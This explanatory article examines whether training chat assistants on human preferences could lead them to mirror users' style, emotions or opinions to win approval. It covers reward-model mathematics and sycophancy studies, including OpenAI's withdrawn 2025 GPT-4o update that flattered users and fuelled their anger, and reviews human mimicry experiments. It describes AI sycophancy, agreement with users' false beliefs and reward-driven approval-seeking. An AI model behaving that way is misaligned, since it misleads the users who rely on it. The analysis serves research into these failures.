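# Could assistants trained on human preferences learn to mirror users to win approval?

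## What mirroring is and how preference training works

Mirroring means behaving more like a partner in response to that partner. Psychologists usually call it mimicry, and much of their work on it concerns body movements, such as one person leaning forward a moment after the other does during a conversation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT can mirror users in text. Their developers train them partly on people's judgements of which reply is better. If people prefer replies that sound like them, share their mood or agree with them, this training could produce an assistant that mirrors users because doing so wins approval.

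Those are three different behaviours, and possible replies to a single message can show the difference. Suppose a tenant writes, "ugh landlord kept my deposit AGAIN over one scratch lol. so mad. pretty sure they legally cant keep ANY of it for scratches??" An assistant might answer, "depends where u live tbh. get an itemised list + check ur lease". This is style mirroring, because the reply copies the tenant's spelling, brevity and informality but shows no anger and leaves the legal claim open.

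Another reply might be, "I am furious just reading this. Twice, over one scratch! Whether the deduction stands depends on local law and your lease, so ask for an itemised list." This is affective mirroring, which matches the emotion a person shows. Or the assistant might calmly write, "You are right. A landlord may not keep any part of a deposit because of scratches." This is stance mirroring, which adopts or endorses a person's opinions, choices or beliefs. Of the three replies, only this one gets the law wrong in places where landlords may charge for damage.

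Affective mirroring is narrower than warmth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training from human judgements, gives an example of a supportive reply to someone panicking about a presentation. The reply calls the situation stressful and suggests one practice run. It acknowledges the panic without sounding panicked, so it is warm but does not mirror the person's emotion.

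Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "imitation". Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023) note in *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated* that some limit the word to matched body movements, while others include preferences and values, as when Anna says that she likes jazz and Bob replies that he does too. They add that it is not yet clear whether copied movements and copied preferences affect people through the same mechanism. The handbook *Automatic Imitation* (Genschow and Cracco, 2025) also covers the copying of emotional expressions in a separate chapter from movement and speech. So evidence that people like a partner who copies their gestures is, on its own, weak evidence about how they would respond to an assistant that copies their politics.

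### Why people mirror each other

The best-known claim in this field comes from *The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999), which gave its name to the nonconscious mimicry of a partner's postures, mannerisms and facial expressions. The paper claims that people unintentionally copy strangers' mannerisms, that they like a confederate (a member of the research team who poses as a participant) more if the confederate copies them, and that empathic people copy more than others do. It proposes that seeing a behaviour makes a person more likely to do the same, even without a motive. The claim about liking matters most for training assistants, because a rating records what the copied person thinks of the copier.

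Communication accommodation theory offers motives for mirroring. Giles (2016), in *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, says a speaker can converge towards the partner's way of talking, diverge from it, or maintain a default. In one experiment, most Welsh participants broadened their accents when an English speaker called Welsh a "dying language", and some began to use Welsh words. In Montreal, a researcher's assistant asked passers-by for directions in French, and nearly half of the English speakers answered in English although they were bilingual.

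The theory gives two reasons to converge. One is social approval, because people tend to like those who resemble them. Speakers with a strong need for approval matched their partners' loudness and pauses more closely than other speakers did. The other is comprehension, since a shared way of talking makes each side easier to follow. An assistant that answers a beginner in a beginner's vocabulary may be copying for this second, good reason. The concern is approval-seeking mirroring, which a model produces because it raised ratings in training rather than because it makes the answer clearer or more useful. Since this definition depends on the cause, a single reply is rarely enough to tell whether the mirroring in it is approval-seeking.

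People can also dislike too much copying. Giles describes a 1979 experiment in which listeners found a speaker patronising when the speaker converged on pronunciation, speech rate and content together. They preferred convergence on rate and content alone. According to the theory, people have a preferred level of convergence and judge a speaker less favourably for exceeding it, which is called over-accommodation. Listeners also thought better of a speaker when they attributed the convergence to a wish to break down cultural barriers than when they attributed it to pressure from the situation. If people judge chatbots in the same way, they would rate a chatbot higher for some mirroring and lower for a lot of it, and they might mark it down sooner if the mirroring looked like a technique.

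### Two measures of copied style

Stance mirroring is fairly easy to count. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses an opinion test in which the prompt describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of answers that match the user's beliefs. Measuring style mirroring takes more care and relies largely on two formulas.

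The first is language style matching, or LSM. It compares two people's rates of function words, the short grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions that people use without keeping track of them. If *a* is one person's rate for a category and *b* is the other's, then

LSM = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

If 12% of a user's words and 8% of an assistant's words are pronouns, the gap is 4 and the sum is 20, so the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The score is 1 when the rates are equal and 0 when only one of the two uses the category. Researchers commonly average the score over nine categories of function word. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) also apply the formula to reply length in *Do language models accommodate their users?*

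LSM measures similarity, which can exist without mirroring. An assistant that writes 8% pronouns to everybody scores 0.8 with this user and a perfect 1 with another who also writes 8%, although it has adapted to neither. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* raises the same problem for human pairs, whose styles may have been alike before they spoke. A high score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline. Blevins and colleagues replace the real reply with a random utterance from the same collection of dialogues and check how far the score drops.

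The convergence score deals with the problem more directly. It asks how much more often a speaker uses a feature when the partner has just used it than the speaker does overall:

Convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the partner's turn had it) − P(reply has the feature)

If half of an assistant's replies contain a negation such as "not" or "never", but 71% do after user messages that contain one, the score is 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) reports about the same score for negations in real ChatGPT conversations. Zero means that the partner's last turn made no difference, and a negative score means divergence. Each speaker gets a separate score, so a researcher can see whether the assistant follows the user or the user follows the assistant.

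The formula is deliberately asymmetric. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) explains that if a partner says only "What?", which contains no article, a reply with an article would not be considered a failure to adapt. The score cannot exceed one minus the speaker's overall rate of using the feature, so a feature that appears in 95% of an assistant's replies cannot score above 0.05. Long replies contain nearly every kind of function word, so a wordy assistant's low score may reflect the length of its replies. Neither formula measures anger or agreement, so a reply could match a user's pronouns exactly while rejecting everything the user believes.

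### How preference training works

A chat assistant starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. Lambert compares how two models complete the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the same family, gives Bush's name and the dates of his presidency, then stops.

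Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to predict those answers. The resulting model can hold a conversation. Preference training then teaches it which of its possible answers people like better.

In the classic version, the model produces two replies to the same prompt and a person picks one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score chosen replies higher than rejected ones. In the most common form, the gap between two scores determines the predicted choice. Equal scores mean a predicted even split, and a one-point lead means people are predicted to pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. In the last step, optimisation, the chat model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm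 adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely, while limiting how far it drifts from where it started. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the chat model directly on the pairs of replies, without a separate reward model.

The person judges the whole reply, so a choice between two answers to the tenant does not record whether the winner had better advice, a friendlier tone or the tenant's own view of the law. The reward model has to infer what counted from many such choices, and it can learn to reward any feature that tends to accompany winning. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and mirroring would fall into that category.

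Commercial systems are more complicated. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In its early assessment, the company attributed the problem to a combination of changes and said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies. It also said that it was researching mirroring but had not yet made that research part of its checks before release.

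The fault in that update is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its judgement less sound. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a similar definition and note that other researchers also count matching a user's stance when nobody has made a factual error. Under the narrower definition, mirroring and sycophancy can occur separately. An assistant that endorses a user's correct opinion mirrors a stance without being sycophantic, while one that praises a bad poem is sycophantic even if the poet never offered an opinion to mirror.

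### The argument in four links, and its rival

The case that preference training teaches assistants to mirror for approval depends on four conditions:

1. The model's replies to the same message vary in how much they mirror the user.
2. People reward the replies that mirror more.
3. The reward model picks up that preference.
4. Optimisation against the reward model makes mirroring more common.

The argument fails if any of these conditions fails. For example, if every candidate reply were equally informal, comparing them could not teach informality. The conditions may also hold for one kind of mirroring and not for another. People might reward agreement, be indifferent to copied punctuation, and dislike an assistant that claims to be furious. Shapira and colleagues express the last step mathematically for agreement with false beliefs. Such agreement grows when agreeing replies are over-represented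 among the highest-scoring replies.

Much of the same behaviour has a simpler explanation. A base model predicts the next words from the preceding text, and human writing is full of repetition, so a good predictor will copy its context without being rewarded for it. *Patterns of Priming in Production (2026)* found that when a language model's completion repeats the grammatical structure of the preceding text, it also tends to repeat more of its words and meaning. Blevins and colleagues had sixteen models take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. The base models generally copied the style of the conversation more than their instruction-tuned versions did, although the tuned models repeated more proper nouns. This is some evidence against approval-seeking as the explanation for copying style, since more training to please people should lead to more copying. The experiment did not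 test whether models mirror emotion or opinion.

People also seem to write mirroring into fictional dialogue. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee examined about 220,000 exchanges from 617 film scripts and found that characters converge on all nine categories of function word, though less than real people do on Twitter. Screenwriters can't win a character's approval by having another character echo its prepositions, so they probably do this because they have absorbed how conversation sounds. A model trained on human text could absorb the same thing.

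A model may also learn to agree with users during supervised fine-tuning, if the example answers agree with the people who asked. Yang and colleagues tested three families of open models after each stage of training and found that sycophancy before preference training was already at least 92% of its level afterwards. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons. By contrast, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization (2026)* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the preference stage in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues also examined. On the opinion test that Yang and colleagues used, the same stage changed OLMo 3's score by about two percentage points.

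The tests differ, and the models seem to differ too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models (2026)* measured how often a model drops its answer when the user merely challenges it. In Tülu 3, this was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it became more common at every stage.

The explanations are also compatible. Copying learned from text could supply the variation that the first link needs, and human choices could then strengthen some of it and weaken the rest. Conversations with a finished assistant cannot separate these causes. Blevins acknowledges that the ChatGPT logs do not show how much of the convergence comes from the original text prediction and how much from later training.

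## When training on preferences would increase mirroring

Optimisation is the easiest of the four links in the argument to study mathematically. Shapira and colleagues work out how far training on a reward model's scores will change what an assistant writes. They focus on agreement with users' false beliefs, but their first theorems hold for any property *g* of a reply that a researcher can score within fixed limits. For mirroring, *g* would be 1 when a reply mirrors the user and 0 when it does not.

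This extends their analysis to mirroring, which they did not study. Their experiments cannot show whether raters or reward models favour it. The extension has some precedent, since *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar mathematics to a rater bias other than a liking for agreement.

### How optimisation reweights replies

In preference training, a number called β sets the balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. A higher β gives more weight to reward. The best possible compromise has a known form:

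new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(β*r*) / *Z*

Here *r* is the reply's reward, exp is the exponential function, and *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) over the starting model's replies, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. At β = 5, if one reply scores 0.2 points more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7. Replies with equal scores keep the same probabilities relative to each other, and a reply that the starting model would never write still has a probability of zero.

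From this, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact condition. Training changes the average of *g* by

Cov(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So mirroring increases exactly when the starting model's mirrored replies tend to have larger weights exp(β*r*) than its other replies.

It doesn't matter why their weights are larger. For example, a reply that mirrors a terse message is short, and raters often prefer longer replies. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that winning replies averaged 192 words and losing ones 160 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. A reward model that learned to favour length could make terse mirroring rarer even if people enjoyed it.

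The condition is easier to read when there are only two kinds of reply, mirrored and plain. If the starting model mirrors in a share *p* of its replies, that share changes by

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) over mirrored replies and *m*₀ is the average over plain ones. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model mirrors half the time, and it shrinks to nothing when the model always or never mirrors. Different behaviours give training different amounts to work with. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, every base model already leaned towards a claim in the prompt, but base models largely kept their answers when a user merely objected.

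When β is small, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change in mirroring is roughly β × *p*(1 − *p*) × the gap in average reward between mirrored and plain replies. Weak optimisation therefore increases mirroring whenever mirrored replies score higher on average.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing *N* replies and sending the user the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-*N*, changes *g* by *N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1)), where *U* is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than a given reply. With *N* = 16, the weight *U*^15 is about 0.00003 for the median reply and 0.86 for one at the 99th percentile.

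Best-of-*N* selects the highest-scoring reply, regardless of how large its lead is. Suppose mirrored replies always scored slightly higher than plain ones and nothing else affected the score. With *N* = 4, a model that mirrored in 40% of its replies would then deliver a mirrored reply 87% of the time, because it would deliver a plain one only if all four draws were plain. Real replies vary in many other ways that affect their scores, so a tiny gap would determine which reply is chosen far less often.

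### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The scores come from people's comparisons. In a Bradley–Terry model, the usual kind of reward model, the score gap that explains a given win rate is the logarithm of the odds:

reward gap = ln(wins / losses)

If mirrored replies beat plain ones in 55% of comparisons, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias as the average log-odds over pairs with one mirrored reply and one plain reply. They use these mixed pairs because comparing two mirrored replies, or two plain ones, gives no direct evidence of whether raters like mirroring. They prove that the average log-odds equals the average reward gap when the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices exactly.

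In practice the fit is imperfect, and its errors can outweigh a small bias. Another theorem gives a safe margin for these errors. If the true and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.2 guarantees a positive reward gap only if the predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average. The gap may still be positive when the errors are larger.

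The bias also has to depend on the user's message. Shapira and colleagues point out that a preference for agreement can favour opposite conclusions when users hold opposite views. Similarly, for style mirroring, raters would have to prefer casual replies when the message is casual and formal replies when it is formal. If they preferred casual replies whatever the message, training would make an assistant casual with everybody, and its convergence score would not necessarily rise.

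### A worked example

Suppose a starting model mirrors in 40% of its replies, and people choose the mirrored reply in 55% of mixed pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that reward is constant within each group, so that every mirrored reply earns 0.2 and every plain reply earns 0. At β = 5, a mirrored reply gets a weight of exp(5 × 0.2), about 2.72, and a plain reply gets a weight of 1. The mirrored share becomes

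0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.64

Raters in this example still choose the plain reply nine times out of twenty, yet mirroring rises from 40% to about 64%. If they preferred plain replies by the same margin, it would fall to about 20%. With no preference it would stay at 40%, however hard the training pushed. The same calculation gives these shares for other values:

| Win rate of mirrored replies | Reward gap | Mirrored share at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
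|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +0.20 | 45% | 64% | 83% |
| 52% | +0.08 | 42% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 35% | 20% | 8% |

A 55% win rate for agreement is at least plausible. Figures in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) imply that when one reply agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in a third.

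A β of 5 is not extreme either. Zhang and colleagues used the equivalent of 10 for direct preference optimisation and 100 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. At β = 100, the formula implies that the example model would mirror the user in practically every reply. Real training runs can stop well short of the ideal solution, so the percentages in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts.

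Repeated training adds to the pressure to mirror. Developers sometimes train in several rounds, each time measuring drift from the latest version of the model instead of the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, *k* such rounds with the same reward have the same effect as multiplying β by *k*. Three rounds at β = 5 would take the example from 40% to 93%.

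The example's least realistic assumption is that every reply within a group earns the same reward. Giles's account of over-accommodation suggests that people can find heavy copying patronising. Suppose nine in ten mirrored replies win 60% of their comparisons with plain replies, while the tenth reads like mockery and wins only 1%. Mirrored replies still win 54% of the time overall, but their average log-odds of winning is slightly negative, at about −0.09, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the frequent narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average can be negative even when the overall win rate is close to 100%.

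Very weak optimisation would then reduce mirroring a little. At β = 5, however, mirroring would rise above the original assistant's rate, to about 82%, because training would nearly eliminate the mocking replies and make the successful ones more common. The mirroring would also be more tactful.

### Experiments on reward gaps and drift

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on questions with known answers. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 128 replies, instructing it to support the user's position in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They scored the replies with three public reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

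On most prompts, truthful replies had the higher average score, but on roughly 30–40%, replies that endorsed the mistake did. That share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?"

The researchers split the prompts according to which kind of reply scored higher, and applied best-of-*N* to a different chat model. As *N* grew, that model agreed with false beliefs more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that a PPO-trained version of the same model was more sycophantic than the version it started from. This is weaker evidence, because they compared two existing public models rather than training one against the rewards they had measured.

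The instructions may also have changed the tone of the replies, not only their content. Replies written to support the user could sound more encouraging or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect a preference for an encouraging tone rather than for agreement. The researchers also derived a penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase in mirroring, but they did not test it.

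Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how agreement grew during training. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge in place of human raters, using pairs of scoring instructions in which one emphasised a value such as supportiveness and the other suppressed it. After 10 training steps, models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to suppress it. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.9% against 36.9%).

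The gap widened as training went on, which fits the theory. But it was far smaller than the 24-point rise in the worked example, even though the researchers had picked 20 values because they were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy.

Zhang and colleagues traced a formatting bias from preference data to behaviour. They removed the examples containing lists from a dataset, then added a few pairs in which a reply with a list beat one without. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Chat models trained on biased rewards then used more of the favoured formatting. The increase was greater when a model kept producing fresh replies for scoring than when it learned from one fixed batch. The experiment did not test whether a reward model can learn the subtler rule of matching each user, because whether people like lists does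 not depend on how they write.

### Why a small preference could be enough

In the worked example, β and the reward gap matter only through their product, so halving the gap and doubling β gives the same result. A faint preference can therefore increase mirroring as much as a strong one if training is stronger, but stronger training won't increase mirroring if raters prefer plain replies. If copying affects how much people like the copier, the size of that effect matters less than whether it is positive and reliable.

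Reliability matters because opposite preferences can cancel out. If half of the raters chose mirrored replies 55% of the time and the other half chose them 45% of the time on the same prompts, the overall win rate would be 50% and the gap would be zero. But if preferences vary with the topic, a reward model can learn the pattern. Suppose the gap were +0.2 on half of all prompts, perhaps those about personal troubles, and −0.2 on the rest. At β = 5, mirroring would rise to 64% on the first half and fall to 20% on the second. The average would be 42%, so reporting only the average would hide nearly all of the change.

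Some evidence from vocabulary suggests that slight human preferences can accompany large changes in a model's word use. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a base Llama model with its post-trained version and identified words that the post-trained version used much more. "Underscore", for example, appeared about 29 times as often. They then asked people to choose between scientific abstracts that were similar in length and content but differed in how many of these words they contained. Of 4,039 usable choices, 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of them.

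However, people chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most. Either the raters who shaped Llama had different tastes from these participants, or something other than raters' taste made the word more common. So a change in a model's behaviour after post-training doesn't by itself show that people preferred the new behaviour.

### Choosing a reply and liking a partner

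Most of the psychological evidence on mimicry comes from experiments in which participants rate a confederate after a whole interaction, whereas raters in preference training usually compare two single replies.

A single reply gives a model little opportunity to copy the user. If liking builds up gradually, comparisons of single replies could miss it. Tests of reward models often have the same limitation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which measures biases including sycophancy, covers only single-turn queries in English and suggests that longer conversations could be especially revealing. Comparing replies side by side also makes copying easier to notice. The effect Chartrand and Bargh described is supposed to work without awareness, and a rater who sees that only one of two replies has borrowed the user's slang may think the copying is a trick.

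The rater may not be the person whom the reply mirrors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe how visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, whereas the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. The case for a similar effect on mirroring seems at least as strong, because a reply that mirrors somebody else's message does not copy the rater.

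The question raters are asked also matters, because people may like a partner who talks as they do and still pick another reply as more helpful. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI used in its April 2025 update are closer to the laboratory situation, since they come from the user the assistant was talking to, possibly after a long conversation.

If laboratory studies reliably found that people like those who mirror them more, that would be evidence, but not proof, that raters choose mirrored replies. Failed replications would not rule it out, because raters might choose mirrored replies for being easier to follow, even if copying does nothing for rapport.

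### Selection without intent

Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, whatever process inside the model produced them, because the reweighting formula contains no term for what the model is trying to do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, explains this in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence its actions. In one example, a pattern makes an AI grab any rubbish in the centre of its view. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training strengthens that pattern.

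A chat model could have an equally simple pattern that makes its replies less formal when the user writes in lower case. If those replies score well, training strengthens the pattern, even if nothing in the model represents the user's feelings. This would still be approval-seeking mirroring as defined earlier, because the ratings caused it.

Training could also strengthen a more general tendency to do whatever wins approval. The essay would call this tendency a motivation, meaning a description that helps predict behaviour, without claiming that the model has anything like a desire. It argues that varied training can favour general motivations because narrow habits help little in unfamiliar situations. It also notes that current models often stay close to what they learned in pretraining, partly because they never try some behaviours that would earn more reward.

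A model that has learned to copy users and one that has learned to seek approval in general could give identical replies throughout training, and differ only when copying stops pleasing people. Suppose a user says it is irritating when chatbots imitate slang, then keeps writing in slang. The first model would keep using slang, while the second would drop it.

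## Laboratory experiments on copied movements, expressions and choices

Chartrand and Bargh claimed that people copy strangers' mannerisms and that they like strangers who copy theirs. These claims need separate evidence, because copying could be a habit that has no effect on the person being copied.

*The Chameleon Effect: A Replication Study* (Förster and colleagues, 2022) repeated Chartrand and Bargh's work on copying. Participants copied smiling, but not foot shaking or face rubbing, and an online atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed.

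The first evidence that being copied increases liking came from a separate experiment, summarised in *Cognitive mechanisms for responding to mimicry from others* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016). Each participant spent 15 minutes with a confederate, taking turns describing photographs. The confederate mirrored the posture, gestures and mannerisms of some participants and kept a neutral posture with the rest. Afterwards, the copied participants rated her as more likeable and the conversation as smoother than the others did.

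Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024) report in *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research* that confederates copied 37 of 72 psychology students and did not copy the other 35. The effect on liking was *d* = 0.56, where *d* is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen copied student would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen uncopied one about 65% of the time. The *p*-value was .020, meaning that if copying made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 50 experiments.

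The groups were small, so the estimate is rough. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.1, which would be hard to notice, to about 1.0, which would be very large. The researchers recorded the sessions but did not count how much copying occurred.

Later results are mixed. Of ten studies that Hale and Hamilton reviewed, only five found a direct link between copying and liking. Some of the others found it under certain conditions. In one, copying increased liking among participants who had chosen to benefit another player in a game, but not among those who had played for themselves. In another, copying made one virtual character more likeable, but not a second character that copied participants in the same way.

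Experiments this small can easily miss a real effect, so a success rate of one half is not terrible. With 36 people per group, an experiment would detect a true effect size of 0.56 only about two times in three. But the review covers published studies, and failed replications are less likely to be published. The reviewers found more consistent effects on helping and donations.

### Avatars that copy head movements

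A confederate who copies somebody may also smile more or pay closer attention, and either could make her more likeable. *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) used avatars to separate copying from other behaviour.

Participants sat at a desk facing a life-size avatar on a screen and took turns with it describing photographs. Sensors on the forehead and upper back tracked their head and torso movements. One avatar mirrored these movements after a delay of 1 or 3 seconds, while another replayed movements from a pilot session. Both avatars otherwise followed the same programme, with pre-recorded speech, blinking and eye contact.

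In Study 1, 50 participants rated their rapport with the copying avatar at 0.69 on average, against 0.63 for the other one, on a scale from 0 to 1 (*p* = .02). This was the only significant effect among eight ratings, which also covered trust, similarity and the smoothness of the conversation. It would not have remained significant after a standard correction for testing eight outcomes. The rapport ratings were about three times as likely if copying had an effect as if it had none (a Bayes factor of about 3), which counts as weak evidence.

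For Study 2, the researchers registered the design, exclusion rules and analysis in advance. They kept testing people until they had complete data from 40 who had not noticed the copying. They calculated that this sample gave them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Study 1. Participants came from Europe or East Asia and met four avatars, two that looked European and two East Asian. This tested a popular explanation for the mixed results, that people respond well to being copied only by people they expect to copy them, such as members of their own group.

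Study 2 did not replicate the rapport effect. Rapport averaged about 0.71 for copying avatars and about 0.70 for the others (*p* = .31), and the data were 3.74 times as likely if copying had no effect as if it had one. Copying also had no significant effect on liking or trust, and participants were no more willing to follow a copying avatar's advice in a virtual maze. Whether the avatar appeared to share the participant's background made no significant difference. Hale and Hamilton consider Study 2 more definitive than Study 1 and suggest that Study 1's result may have been a false positive.

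Still, all three average ratings in Study 2 slightly favoured the copying avatars, and the difference in trust was close to significant (*p* = .06). The experiment is good evidence against an effect as large as Study 1's, but much weaker evidence against a tiny one. Even a tiny effect could matter for assistants, because strong optimisation can amplify it.

### What the copier is compared with

The classic experiments compare a confederate who copies with one who deliberately does not. Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues (2020), in *The Reverse Chameleon Effect*, argue that this comparison probably exaggerates the benefits of copying. Confederates have to know whether to copy, so their expectations can affect how they treat participants. Holding back natural movements takes effort, and participants may notice the strain. And if the theory is right that people copy each other all the time,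 a confederate who never does so is behaving strangely, so participants might give the copier an ordinary rating and mark the other confederate down.

Their own experiment replaced the confederate with Virtuo, a virtual man who asked 117 Dutch speakers about groceries. He either copied their head movements after 2 seconds or replayed the previous participant's, which were just as natural. Participants then rated how likeable, friendly, funny, attractive and intelligent he was. When Virtuo copied them as a mirror would, they rated him slightly higher than when he did not copy them, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .20). Two analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data gave *p*-values of .056 and .025. Choosing analyses that way makes false positives more likely, so the planned result deserves more weight.

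In a further condition, Virtuo copied participants anatomically. When they turned their heads to their own left, he turned to his own left, which is the opposite side of the room. Participants rated this Virtuo lower than the one who did not copy them (*p* = .04). An exact copy of someone's action can therefore make a worse impression than an unrelated action, perhaps because a partner who keeps turning the other way seems inattentive.

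To test the control-group problem, Trzmielewska and colleagues had psychology students interview 538 people in person about their studies for seven minutes. The interviewers either copied the participants or behaved in one of four other ways. Participants then rated how much they liked the interviewer on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the interviewer did | Participants | Median liking | Difference from copying |
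|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the participant's movements | 235 | 5.86 | |
| Made natural but unrelated movements | 81 | 5.71 | Not significant |
| Had no instructions about movement | 74 | 5.71 | Not significant |
| Snapped fingers and rotated a pen | 72 | 5.43 | Lower, *p* = .008 |
| Sat still | 76 | 4.79 | Lower, *p* < .001 |

Copying appears to raise liking by more than a full point compared with a motionless interviewer, but by only 0.15 compared with one who moved normally, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants also liked the motionless interviewers less than those who made unrelated movements (*p* = .003), although neither group copied anyone. Much of the classic effect may therefore be a dislike of people who sit motionless.

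The experiment has weaknesses. The interviewers knew what they were meant to do, and nobody filmed them to check that they did it. Interviewers without instructions may have copied participants spontaneously, which would shrink the gap between them and the deliberate copiers. Two interns also ran the no-instruction condition separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. The comparison with the unrelated-movement condition is more informative, because the researchers told those interviewers not to copy.

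In preference data, raters usually choose between two fluent replies that both respond to the message, and they rarely see anything like the motionless interviewer. The closer parallel is therefore the comparison with a partner who moves naturally, in which copying made little difference.

### Pooling the results

Trzmielewska and colleagues also combined 18 earlier comparisons in a small meta-analysis. The average effect (*d* = 0.85, 95% interval 0.64 to 1.05) was larger than the effect in the original experiment. The results varied widely, and they attribute about 75% of that variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance.

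The choice of control condition could explain some of these differences. The effects that the researchers list average about 1.0 in the 11 comparisons with a still or blank-faced partner, and about 0.56 in the seven where the partner moved without copying. These are simple averages rather than a formal test, and the two sets of studies differ in other ways. For instance, Kulesza co-wrote at least five of the 11.

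Even 0.56 may be too high. The table lists *d* = 0.62 and *p* = .64 for a 2003 experiment by van Swol with 54 people. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, an effect of 0.62 would give a *p*-value of about .03, so these figures can't both describe such a comparison. A 2005 experiment by Drury and van Swol has a similar mismatch, with *d* = 0.20 and *p* = .90 for two groups of 38. Neither experiment found an effect, so if the listed effect sizes are wrong, the meta-analysis counts two null results as modest positive effects.

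Publication bias could inflate the average further. When journals favour significant results, small published studies tend to report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. The researchers found no clear sign of this pattern (*p* = .435), but such tests often miss bias with only 18 studies and results that differ this much. The same calculation roughly estimates the effect in a study with no sampling error at 1.20, but the interval, from 0.28 to 2.12, is too wide to show much about whether bias inflated the average.

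### Copied facial expressions

Experiments on facial expressions come closer to affective mirroring than experiments on movements such as crossing the legs, because expressions show emotion. Trzmielewska and colleagues describe a method, introduced by Kulesza and colleagues in 2015, that replaces the live partner with a recording of a woman. She seems to interact with the participant over a computer, and either copies the participant's facial expressions or keeps a neutral face.

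The effects are among the largest in the field. They were *d* = 1.50 among 215 students in the 2015 experiment and *d* = 1.68 among 128 in a 2018 experiment by Bocian and colleagues. But a recording can't react to participants, so the method depends on them making the expected expression at the expected moment. In both experiments the researchers recorded the sessions but didn't measure how well the faces matched.

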